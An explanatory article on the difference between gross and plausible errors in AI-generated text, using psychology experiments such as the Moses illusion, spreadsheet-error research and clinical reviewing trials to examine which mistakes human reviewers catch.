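# Gross errors and plausible errors in AI output, and which of them human reviewers catch

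## What are gross errors and plausible errors?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now draft letters, summaries, legal papers and computer code. The drafts contain mistakes, and the usual safeguard is a human reviewer who checks the output before anyone uses it and can correct or reject it. How well this works depends partly on the kind of mistake. A gross error is one that nearly any competent person would recognise on reading it, without looking anything up, such as a recommendation to use glue as a pizza topping. A plausible error, such as crediting a real quotation to the wrong author, fits its surroundings, and recognising it takes special knowledge, a source, a calculation or a test.

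A popular version of this distinction appears in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026), which describes obvious hallucinations as easy to catch and convincing false answers as the real problem. Its examples include *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and reality in which the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations. "Hallucination", the common word for a false statement from a language model, does not distinguish between the two kinds of error. Axios also uses it for obvious mistakes, while Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reserve it for plausible falsehoods.

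### Gross to whom?

Whether a mistake is gross or plausible depends on who reads it. Apixaban is a drug that prevents blood clots. Its FDA label, *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, lists standard tablets of 2.5 and 5 mg and a highest recommended dose of 10 mg twice a day. A pharmacist who reads "50 mg twice a day" sees the mistake at once, because nobody takes ten tablets of apixaban together. A patient who has never heard of the drug has no reason to doubt the number. But the patient may catch other mistakes that the pharmacist would miss, such as a note that names the wrong knee for the patient's surgery.

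Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, treat error as something that a fluent text and its reader produce together. They put questions to four chatbots, some about things that do not exist, and three members of the research team judged the answers. One question asked about changes in a "UNESCO Charter on AI Education". Google's Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway, and none of the three evaluators reported it. Three evaluators and 23 questions are too few to establish a rate. The paper's larger thesis also seems to merge whether a claim is false with whether a reader notices, and only the second depends on the reader.

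This makes the two kinds awkward to measure. If "plausible" came to mean "the reviewer missed it", the claim that reviewers miss plausible errors would be true by definition. So a researcher has to specify a reader and sort the errors before that reader sees them, according to whether the reader could recognise each one with the ordinary competence of the job or would need to check the drug chart. Some errors will still be borderline.

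### Four errors in one letter

In an invented example, a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge letters, which tell patients and their family doctors what happened on the ward and what to do next. A patient with a clot in the leg is going home three weeks into treatment with apixaban. The ward doctor who reads and signs the draft does not have the drug chart open. The draft contains four mistakes.

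| Mistake in the draft | To the doctor who signs | If someone acts on it | Would a person write it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge date in the year 2206 | Gross | Harmless | Yes, by swapping two digits of 2026 |
| "Take 5,000 tablets a day" | Gross | Grave | Hardly ever |
| Follow-up clinic on the third floor, when it is on the second | Plausible | Harmless | Yes |
| Apixaban 10 mg twice a day, when it should be 5 mg | Plausible | Grave | Yes |

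The apixaban error is hard to see because the dose was correct earlier in the treatment. The FDA's label sets 10 mg twice a day for the first seven days after such a clot and 5 mg twice a day from then on, so the draft gives a real dose of the right drug for the right disease, two weeks out of date. To spot the error, the doctor has to know when treatment began and count the days. The FDA warns that apixaban can cause serious, potentially fatal bleeding. Grissinger, of the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, places drugs of this type among the "high-alert" medications, those with which a mistake is especially likely to do serious damage. Analysts at the Authority examined 831 errors with four such drugs from a single year's reports. A doubled dose will not injure every patient who takes it, but this line needs a second look more than any other in the letter, and it looks too ordinary to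 prompt one.

Taking 5,000 tablets would kill anyone, but nobody could follow that instruction. Harm if missed is the expected damage if the reviewer lets an error pass, so it has to account for the chance that a pharmacist or patient stops the error later. Here one of them almost certainly would, so the harm if missed is very low.

The table covers three separate properties of an error: how easily a reader notices it, how much harm it does, and whether a human would have made it. People confuse them, perhaps because an absurd mistake seems both dangerous and unlike anything a human would write. The year 2206, for example, is absurd, but it is harmless and an ordinary typing slip.

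Safety engineers have long rated the harm a failure does separately from how easily it is noticed. In failure mode and effects analysis, which hospitals adopted from the aerospace and car industries, a team lists what could go wrong and scores each failure for severity, probability and detectability. The team then multiplies the three scores and ranks the failures by the result. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, tested the method in two English hospitals and objected to the multiplication because the scores are ranks, so an 8 for severity is not twice as bad as a 4. With detectability at 8, a frequent nuisance (severity 3, probability 8) and a rare disaster (severity 8, probability 3) both come to 192. The separate scores are still a sensible way to describe a failure.

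Studies of AI-written medical text usually record how harmful an error was but not how visible it was. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study from a Japanese hospital, researchers found 19 hallucinations and rated ten as major (affecting diagnosis or treatment) and nine as minor. Five of the six outright fabrications were major, as were five of the twelve errors of context. These ratings don't show how many of the ten major errors a hurried doctor would have noticed. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, in which ten physicians commented on AI-written summaries of patient records, includes a case that closely resembles the apixaban line. One summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when it was "moderate". Both words are normal in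 that sentence, and the difference can change the treatment.

A gross error does not always stop at the first person who could recognise it. In 2013 a nurse at a San Francisco hospital had an electronic order to give a 16-year-old 39 antibiotic tablets. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), the dose seemed like a lot to her, and she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the barcode, the system confirmed 39, and she wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. Then she gave him the tablets. The correct dose was one, according to UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), an interview with a senior physician at the hospital. No language model was involved, but the case shows that a computer's confirmation can be enough to override a person's correct suspicion.

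### Would a human have made it?

The best-known argument about the third property is in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2025). They begin with what people know about human mistakes. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, and they make more when tired. Mistakes also cluster, so someone who makes one calculus mistake usually makes others. Someone who is bad at calculus will also often admit it, which warns others to expect mistakes. Many familiar checks rely on these patterns or on long experience of particular mistakes. For example, casinos rotate their dealers, and surgical teams mark the limb before operating and count the instruments afterwards.

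Schneier and Sanders argue that language models break this pattern because their errors come at seemingly random points across all topics. A model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong. Checks that rely on errors clustering or coming with warnings may therefore fail. For example, a senior doctor reading a trainee's letter looks hard at the unusual drug and the odd blood result, and if those are right, she does not check the appointment details closely. This works because a trainee who gets the hard parts right has usually got the easy ones right too. If a model's mistakes do not cluster in the hard parts, getting those parts right is weak evidence that the rest is correct. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) starts from the same observation that a model can answer one prompt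 correctly and make a confident, plausible mistake on a similar one, and that users do not at first know where it is weak.

Kalai and colleagues attribute the missing warnings to the way language models are tested. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a stranger's birthday has roughly one chance in 365 of scoring, while abstaining has none, so developers who tune models to do well on such tests end up tuning them to guess. The researchers asked an open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all valid calendar dates but wrong.

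This part of the argument is now dated. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. The rest are partial answers and refusals. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%, so on this test they almost never give a false answer when they lack the right one. The rate measures restraint and is a poor guide to knowledge, since the next lowest, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. It is also unclear how far this restraint carries over to longer work, because a three-page letter with a hundred small facts in it doesn't give a model the obvious chance to decline that a quiz question does.

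The claim that AI mistakes are weird also needs some correction. Schneier and Sanders themselves note that small changes of wording alter people's answers to opinion polls as well as models' answers. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave everyday reasoning problems to 142 people and 46 language models and found that the two groups made mistakes on similar problems. When the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, both do well at predicting what happens to the soup. When the soup is on the table instead, both often fail to say that it gets colder. People were right 71% of the time. The stronger models did better, with 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for GPT-5.2, but their pattern of answers was less like the human one, so we can't infer how the best systems fail from the overall similarity to people on this test.

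LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, come closest to testing the third property. They collected wrong answers to visual puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids, and reconstructed each wrong answer as a short program where they could. They then trained classifiers to tell from the programs whether a person or a machine had made the error. For the two model set-ups that were more accurate than people, the classifiers scored between 0.57 and 0.63, which was not reliably better than the chance score of 0.5. However, people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. Across the 400 puzzles, the correlation between human and machine success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between the model set-ups.

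Coloured grids are very different from discharge letters, and the classifiers were given only rough features of each program. Still, the result suggests a more exact version of Schneier and Sanders's point. A model's mistakes may be strange more because of where they occur than because of how the wrong answers look.

That would also explain why an error no human would make can be hard to see. The reviewer sees only the text, not how the error came about. In the study by Oliveira and colleagues, Gemini described a nonexistent "AI & Democracy Summit" in Brussels in April 2025, including its topics and outcomes, and cited credible sources on those topics. An honest reporter would not write up a conference that never took place, but the write-up reads like any other. A reviewer who looks for the mistakes a colleague would make will check the names and dates, but may never check whether the event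 happened.

### Counting what reviewers notice

The basic measure is the catch rate, the share of errors of a given kind that a reviewer notices under stated conditions of time, knowledge and tools. A reviewer who marked every line as wrong would catch every error, so researchers also need to count false alarms, which are correct passages marked as wrong. Suppose a researcher takes 100 correct discharge letters and changes the apixaban dose in 20 of them. A doctor who marks 12 of the 20 changed doses has a catch rate of 60%. If she also marks the dose in 8 of the 80 unchanged letters, her false alarm rate is 10%.

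The altered doses are planted errors, known mistakes that someone puts into the material on purpose. Without planted errors, a catch rate is hard to calculate, because a record of the errors that reviewers found leaves out the ones they missed. The protocol for *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a study of AI-written discharge documents, has this limit. The treating physician lists every error he or she detects under seven headings, with wrong dosages and wrong follow-up plans both under "factual errors". The list can show what kinds of error physicians find, but calculating a catch rate would require someone else to establish how many errors there were.

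*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) applies the method with a language model as the checker. The researchers took 1,929 questions and planted three grades of wrong answer: a plausible alternative, a clearly wrong answer on the right topic, and an answer to a different question. They measured detection with d′, a statistic that combines catches and false alarms and is zero for a checker who cannot tell right from wrong. It was 2.57 for the plausible answers, 3.07 for the clearly wrong ones and 5.08 for the unrelated ones, but only 1.78 for the model's own mistakes. People might show a different pattern, but the same design can be applied directly to them.

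Planted errors may not resemble natural ones. For *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), researchers had a model write faulty programs like a beginner's. Human annotators thought students had written 164 of the 196 programs, and rated the model's errors as more plausible student mistakes than real students' errors, 4.27 against 3.78. But the model's programs each tended to contain one clean, textbook misunderstanding, whereas real students' errors were more diffuse. The rate at which reviewers catch planted errors may therefore overstate or understate how well they catch natural ones.

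By these measures, and leaving aside the harm done by the errors that remain, the value of human review depends on which kind of error current AI systems make more often and which kind reviewers catch. A reviewer who catches nearly every gross error and a third of the plausible ones removes most errors if most are gross, but little more than a third if hardly any are.

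## Why do readers notice some errors and miss others?

Readers notice an error when it contradicts something they know or expect. "Take 5,000 tablets a day" contradicts anyone's idea of a dose, but a doctor will see nothing wrong with "Apixaban 10 mg twice a day" until they remember when the treatment began. Readers miss some errors because they lack the relevant knowledge, but they also miss errors that contradict things they know. Psychologists have studied this second kind for more than forty years, mostly with trick questions.

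### Moses on the ark

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people usually answer "two", even if they know that the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson demonstrated this "Moses illusion" in 1981, in experiments that Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) describe in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*. Participants answered four such trick questions as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time, although they knew the relevant facts and had been warned that some questions might be unanswerable. When Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements to judge true or false, participants accepted 26.5% of the false ones. The illusion disappeared when the substituted name had no connection to the story, such as Nixon.

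Reder and Kusbit (1991) tested several explanations for why people miss a wrong name in a question, and Kamas, Reder and Ayers review the results in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (1996). The results count against three explanations. The first is that people notice the wrong name but politely answer the question they think the speaker meant. Spotting the error should then be easier than ignoring it, but people were faster and made fewer mistakes when told to ignore it. The second is that people skim past the name, but when they read word by word on a screen, they spent, if anything, longer on wrong names they missed than on those they caught. The third is that the right fact doesn't come to mind in time, but studying the facts beforehand made people's answers quicker and more often correct without helping them catch the wrong names.

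The remaining explanation is partial matching, in which a reader compares each term with what they remember about the topic and accepts it if enough of it fits. Suppose a reader remembers five things about Noah: he was biblical, male, a leader, spoke with God and survived the Flood. Moses has four of these features and Nixon has two, so a reader who accepts any name with at least three would accept Moses in Noah's place but reject Nixon. Partial matching usually works well, since people rarely ask about a fact in exactly the words in which the listener learned it.

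If this is right, a less similar impostor should be easier to catch. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, gave 200 people 20 trivia questions, half of them distorted. One group saw close impostors such as Moses, and the other weaker ones such as Goliath. With unlimited time and instructions to think hard, people caught 30.1% of the close impostors and 47.2% of the weaker ones. With five seconds per question and a pattern of crosses to memorise, they caught 13.5% and 28.9%. Easier conditions and weaker impostors each raised the catch rate by roughly 15 to 18 percentage points, but even with both, people missed more than half of the errors.

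An earlier Dutch experiment by Van Oostendorp and de Mul, which asked people to judge statements true or false, had a similar result. Participants accepted 29% of the false statements when the wrong name was closely related to the right one and 16% when it was not, according to a table of two decades of such studies in Büttner's *Moses and the Ark* (2002). The overall rates vary a good deal with the questions and the form of the task, so the comparison within each experiment is more informative than any single figure.

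Paying readers for accuracy helps less than giving them time. In two of their experiments, Speckmann and Unkelbach paid some students 30 cents for each right answer and deducted 30 cents for each wrong one. These students missed the error in an average of 7.8 out of 20 distorted questions, compared with 8.9 for students whose pay did not depend on their answers. They skipped more questions but did not give more correct answers overall. The researchers estimated that preventing one mistake cost about €4 per person.

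People who miss an error often have some doubt about their answer. In one experiment by Beucler and colleagues, participants who had to answer quickly reported an average confidence of 71% in their wrong answers to distorted questions, compared with 87% in their right answers to sound ones. They seem to have sensed a slight mismatch, but not enough to change their answer. The nurse who thought 39 tablets was a lot had a much clearer doubt, but she still gave them.

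### More suspicious or more accurate?

A reader who becomes more suspicious can catch more errors, but will also raise more false alarms. In the example with five features, a suspicious reader might require all five to match and so reject Moses. That reader would also wrongly reject Noah if they had forgotten that he spoke with God. To catch more errors without raising more false alarms, the reader has to check the feature on which the two men differ.

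In two experiments, Kamas and colleagues asked people questions that contained a wrong word, such as "Moses" in a question about Noah's ark, and printed that word in capitals in some of them. Participants missed 25% of the errors in capitals and 34% of the others. However, in the first experiment they also rejected 9% of the sound questions that had a word in capitals, against 4% of the rest. The capitals made people slightly better at telling sound questions from distorted ones, but part of the gain in detecting errors came from a greater readiness to call any question faulty.

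Another of their experiments is closer to a reviewer's job. One group answered the questions and watched for distortions, while a second group only had to say whether each question was distorted. The second group took longer but still missed 38% of the distortions in questions about facts they knew. The groups did not differ reliably on a statistical measure of how well they told distorted questions from sound ones. This suggests that people don't get much better at noticing errors when looking for them is their only task.

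### Errors that suit the topic

Readers can miss even an absurd statement if its words are closely related. In 1993 Barton and Sanford gave people short passages and then asked where to bury the survivors. According to Büttner's table, 60% of participants noticed the problem. Only 17.5% noticed when the question was about burying "the injured", who are also alive, and 23% noticed when it was about "the surviving dead", a contradiction in terms.

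The setting made a large difference. Depending on the wording, between 26% and 46% of people noticed that the question was about burying survivors when it described an air crash, compared with between 73% and 93% when it described a bicycle crash. An air crash, unlike a bicycle crash, suggests burials, so the question as a whole seems normal and the reader has little reason to examine the word "survivors".

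These experiments show that many people miss an error as gross as burying the living when it fits the topic. A reviewer of a long medical letter may likewise miss a gross error in a sentence where every word is medical.

Similar sounds add to the effect. In *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* (2000), Shafto and MacKay asked about the famous line that Louis Armstrong spoke when he first set foot on the moon. People usually accepted the question, although they knew that Louis was the jazz musician. In a second experiment, according to Büttner's figures, participants caught 91% of unrelated names, 70% of names related in meaning, and 51% of names related in both meaning and sound. Hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, and hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, are similar in both ways.

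### Misspellings and real words

Nearly every reader knows enough to catch spelling errors. "Graeter" is not an English word, so a reader can recognize it as a mistake whatever the rest of the sentence says. "Form" typed in place of "from" is a real word, so a reader can tell it is wrong only from the grammar and meaning around it, and someone who is following the meaning may read it as "from" without noticing. A spell-checker that only looks up each word in a dictionary will miss it too.

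Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, planted three kinds of errors in passages for people to correct. The spelling errors were non-words such as "graeter" and "suonds". The grammar errors were real words in the wrong form, such as snow that "plaster itself" on a mountain. The meaning errors were grammatical and correctly spelled. For example, one sentence said that icy masses move downhill partly because the snow on them is "never building up". To see that "never" is wrong, a proofreader has to follow the explanation and realise that the weight of accumulating snow pushes the ice down.

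Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, cites overall catch rates from proofreading research of 81% for simple spelling errors and 66% for more complex ones. The gap fits the idea that an error is harder to catch when a glance at the word is not enough. However, Panko does not define the complex errors as real words, so the figures do not directly compare non-words like "graeter" with real-word errors like "form". He adds that catch rates fall sharply for longer words and more complex material.

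### Wrong formulas and missing lines

Spreadsheets and computer programs contain many errors that involve no wrong words. People working alone find only 20% to 40% of the errors in the program code they inspect, according to Panko's review. For spreadsheets, the average is 60%, from nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Some errors are much harder to find than others. In a 2004 study by Anderson, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors, and none of them found all 14. Fewer than 60% found even the simplest error, and fewer than 10% found each of the three hardest.

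Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, found no evidence for the common assumption that a quick look will at least find the worst errors, and cited research in which people were poor at recognising even serious ones.

Panko divides spreadsheet errors into three types. Mechanical errors are slips such as typing the wrong number or pointing a formula at the wrong cell. Logic errors are wrong methods, such as adding a percentage to the total when it applies only to wages. Omissions leave out something the spreadsheet needs. His reviews do not give a separate catch rate for each type, but the errors that remain after people finish their work provide indirect evidence.

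In *Hitting the Wall* (Panko, 1996), 72 business students built a spreadsheet to price a wall. The task was deliberately simple. A crew of two would work three eight-hour days at $10 an hour each, with 20% on top of wages for benefits. The students then had to add the cost of materials and a 30% profit margin. Twenty-seven of the spreadsheets were wrong, and Panko counted 30 errors in them. Seventeen were omissions, 13 were logic errors and none were clearly mechanical. In 11 of the omissions, the student forgot that the crew had two people.

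That error survived because each step is correct arithmetic and the total looks reasonable. Three days of eight hours make 24 hours, which come to $240 at $10 an hour and $288 with benefits. Adding $480 for bricks and the profit margin gives a bid of $998. The right bid is $1,373, but a student who rereads the spreadsheet finds no false number because the mistake is a missing multiplication by two.

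Nineteen of the students with errors then tried to correct their own spreadsheets after 20 minutes of instruction, and three succeeded. In two experiments by Galletta and colleagues, people who inspected spreadsheets someone else had built found about half of the errors. Panko suspects that whatever leads a person to make an error also makes the error hard for that person to see.

The counts from the wall task do not measure catch rates, since mechanical slips may be absent either because the students rarely made any or because they corrected them immediately. The mix of errors also depends on the task. In a later experiment that Panko reports, 23% of the errors were mechanical. Panko also cites a 1984 study by Allwood that gives better evidence about omissions. People solving statistics problems did not often omit things while working, but omissions made up a disproportionate share of the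 errors that remained at the end, which suggests that people had corrected other kinds of error more successfully.

A missing item is harder to notice than a wrong number because it isn't on the page to clash with what the reader knows. Suppose the patient in the discharge letter often takes ibuprofen for back pain. Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in someone on apixaban, and the draft does not tell the patient to avoid it. Every sentence in the letter may be true, so to notice the gap, the doctor has to stop following the text and ask what a letter to this patient should contain. Checking software can have the same difficulty. Panko points out that a forgotten spreadsheet row does not leave a blank row behind.

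### How far away is the contradiction?

The errors in the discharge letter also differ in where the reader must look for the fact that contradicts them. Suppose the letter gives the treatment's start date on the first page and the dose on the third.

| Error in the letter | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| "Tkae one tablet" | The reader's vocabulary |
| Discharge date in the year 2206 | The reader's knowledge of the current year |
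| Apixaban 10 mg in the third week | The start date two pages earlier, and the rule that the dose drops after seven days |
| Clinic on the third floor | The hospital's directory |
| No warning about ibuprofen | The reader's own idea of what the letter should include |

The first two errors conflict with what every reader already knows. To catch the apixaban error, the doctor has to connect two facts that are far apart in the letter. By the third page she probably remembers only roughly when treatment began, and "a few weeks ago" is too vague to contradict the dose. Even careful reading of the letter won't reveal the wrong floor, because nothing in the letter conflicts with it.

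Software testers call a reliable way of knowing the right answer an "oracle". Panko says the lack of an oracle is probably the most serious problem in testing spreadsheets with trial inputs, because often no one has done the calculation before. A reviewer of an AI summary can in principle use the original document as the oracle, but reading a 40-page patient record takes the time that the summary was supposed to save.

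The experiments on Moses and the ark did not vary the distance between two conflicting passages, so this part of the explanation rests more on reasoning than on measurement. There is some evidence that position within a sentence matters. In 1987 Baker and Wagner planted false information in either the main clause or a subordinate one. According to Büttner, listeners caught 89% of the errors in main clauses and 81% of those in subordinate clauses. In written paragraphs the rates were 80% and 69%. Kamas and colleagues explain that people examine information less closely when the sentence presents it as already known. For example, "The patient, who has severe aortic stenosis, will see the cardiologist in May" directs attention to the appointment, so a wrong "severe" is easier to miss there than in a sentence about the diagnosis.

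### Knowing the right answer

Readers can't catch an error if they lack the knowledge it contradicts, but having that knowledge helps less than one might expect. In one experiment, Speckmann and Unkelbach checked afterwards whether participants could name the right person or thing for each question, and they could in 73% of cases. Excluding the other cases reduced the illusion only from 54% to 52%, so lack of knowledge explained little of it.

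Results on expertise are mixed. In Shafto's proofreading study, people with larger vocabularies did better, with a correlation of 0.46 after allowing for age, but hours spent reading or writing each day made little difference. Speckmann and Unkelbach cite a 2017 study by Cantor and Marsh in which expertise reduced the Moses illusion. Galletta and colleagues found that accountants caught slightly more spreadsheet errors than business students. People with more spreadsheet experience worked faster than beginners but did not find more errors.

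Whether readers notice an error seems to depend on whether they think of the particular fact that separates the right answer from the wrong one. In their last experiment, Kamas and colleagues put another question just before the distorted one. According to Büttner's summary, people missed 30% of the distortions when this question brought out a difference between the two names, as in "What sea did Moses part?" They missed 42% after an unrelated question and 41% after one about something the two names had in common. So a reminder of how Moses differs from Noah helped, although studying the correct fact about Noah had not.

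This may be why the pharmacist catches "50 mg twice a day" so easily. The usual tablet sizes are part of how she thinks about apixaban, and 50 mg contradicts them directly. She also knows that the dose drops after the first week, but reading "10 mg twice a day" does not remind her of it, because 10 mg is a correct dose for some patients. To catch the second error, she would need to ask herself what distinguishes a patient on 10 mg from one on 5 mg.

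### Does smooth prose hide errors?

AI drafts usually read well, and that smoothness may itself make readers less careful. The main experimental support comes from *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (Song and Schwarz, 2008), in which people read questions in either an easy-to-read or a hard-to-read font. Those who saw the hard-to-read font were more likely to notice that a question about the ark named Moses instead of Noah. Song and Schwarz conclude that people rely less on the first answer that comes to mind when reading takes effort.

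This finding calls for caution because the difficult font also made people less likely to answer an undistorted question correctly. Similarly, part of the improvement from capital letters came from a general readiness to reject questions. Suspicion can also reduce the illusion without any change to the print. Speckmann and Unkelbach mention an experiment in which a fishy smell had this effect, apparently because people associate such smells with something being wrong. And slow reading is not enough, since Reder and Kusbit's participants spent at least as long on the wrong names they missed as on those they caught.

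These experiments varied how easy the font was to read, while the worry about AI concerns well-built sentences and a confident tone. The Moses question misleads people even though it is short and plain. Closeness of meaning has much stronger support than fluency as an explanation for why readers miss errors.

Fluent prose could still matter indirectly. A tired or careless human writer often leaves misspellings and broken sentences, which may prompt a reader to check the facts as well. A polished draft with the same factual errors lacks that prompt. Whether obvious mistakes make people check more carefully is a separate question with its own evidence.

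### From trivia questions to AI drafts

None of these experiments used AI output, but the explanation should largely carry over because it concerns the reader's memory and attention. A doctor who misses "severe" in place of "moderate" would miss it whether a colleague or a language model wrote it. In AI drafts, wrong words that are close in meaning to the right ones should also be harder to catch than unrelated words, and omissions should be harder to catch than many errors that are visible on the page.

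However, a figure such as 30% for close impostors is a poor guide to how many wrong doses a doctor would miss, because the experiments differ from real reviewing in ways that push the catch rate in opposite directions. Psychologists chose the trick questions because they fool people, and typically made half of the questions in an experiment faulty. Real drafts may contain far fewer errors, and reviewers may become less alert when errors are rare. But a doctor checking a letter knows the subject, is responsible for the patient and can look things up.

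Language models may often produce wrong words that are close to the right ones. A model generates words that are likely in the context, so its wrong words tend to be the sort a reader expects there. For example, the three false birthdays that a model gave for Adam Kalai were all valid dates. But this tendency doesn't establish how many of a model's errors are of this kind.

The spreadsheet results are harder to apply to AI drafts, because an AI draft has no single author. The reviewer did not write it, and is in that respect more like Galletta's inspectors, who found about half of the errors, than Panko's students, who mostly failed to correct their own. But the reviewer often told the model what to write. If a builder asks for a bid and forgets to mention that the crew has two people, the model may price the work of one. The builder then reviews a bid that omits the same detail he forgot.

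## How many errors in AI output do reviewers catch?

The catch rates available so far come from trials with errors planted in AI output or in advice that participants believed came from an AI. Cases from real work include only the mistakes that someone eventually found.

### Doctors editing messages to patients

The trial that most resembles ordinary reviewing is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, doctors corrected about one third of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one doctor corrected all four.

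Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged that error, although the child's symptoms were textbook signs of the condition.

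Some of these errors are hard to classify as gross or plausible. The vaccination advice is plausible because, like the apixaban dose, it used to be right. A typo in a drug name is gross if it produces a non-word and plausible if it produces the name of another drug. The ketoacidosis draft is the hardest to classify. A primary care doctor should know the signs, and the patient's message contained them, but the draft's general advice about stomach viruses may well have been sound for a child who had one. To see the problem, the doctor had to diagnose ketoacidosis from the message and then notice that the reply didn't mention it.

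Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without editing it. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 failed to correct each error. So for each error, at least four doctors changed something else in the message but left the error in place.

The trial gives a catch rate for these doctors, but without a comparison group it can't show whether they would have caught a higher share of errors in a colleague's drafts, or made fewer mistakes by writing the replies themselves. It also counts only corrections, so a doctor who noticed an error but thought it too minor to fix is recorded as having missed it. That might explain some of the misses on the typo, but it is unlikely to explain those on the ketoacidosis.

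Nine in ten of the doctors said the drafts were trustworthy, and three quarters said they were safe to use. The researchers suggest that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound.

### Physicians with flawed advice on a diagnosis

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from 2025. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and for each case they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a set in which the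 researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

Doctors earned points under the scheme set out in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), for naming likely diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, for their final choice and for sensible next steps. Doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9% on this scale, and doctors with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The first group chose the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

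These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the cases were equally hard and the second group matched the first on the three with sound advice, it averaged about 62% on the three with errors, both for the overall score and for the final diagnosis. On these assumptions, bad advice lowered the doctors' accuracy in the final diagnosis by nearly 30 percentage points, but they still got more than half of the affected cases right.

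This 62% is not a catch rate, and the true rate could be higher or lower. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and a doctor who never looked at the flawed recommendation could get the case right without catching anything. A doctor who rejected the bad advice could still get the case wrong, because he or she then had to work without the good advice that the comparison group had. Good advice could make a large difference. In another trial by members of the same team, 58 physicians scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where the researchers work. Subtracting one trial's result from the other's would not be sound, but some of the first trial's 30-point gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than belief in bad advice.

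Wrong AI advice seems to be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of generative AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy below baseline.

ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but its age matters less here than in a study of how often models make mistakes, because the researchers chose the errors themselves. NEJM Clinician describes these errors as clinically significant, which, as with the Japanese discharge summaries, refers to how harmful they are, not how easy they are to notice. In a follow-up trial with ChatGPT-5.1, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians scored 7.6 points higher when they also saw accuracy cues, some of them based on other AI models.

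### Does experience help?

An experiment with radiologists gives a more direct measure. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 of them to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was the work of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

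| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A wrong BI-RADS rating is a plausible error because no number on the scale looks absurd by itself, so the radiologist has to read the image again to check it. The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI suggested the correct rating. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to reach the right rating, but they still gave a wrong rating more than half of the time.

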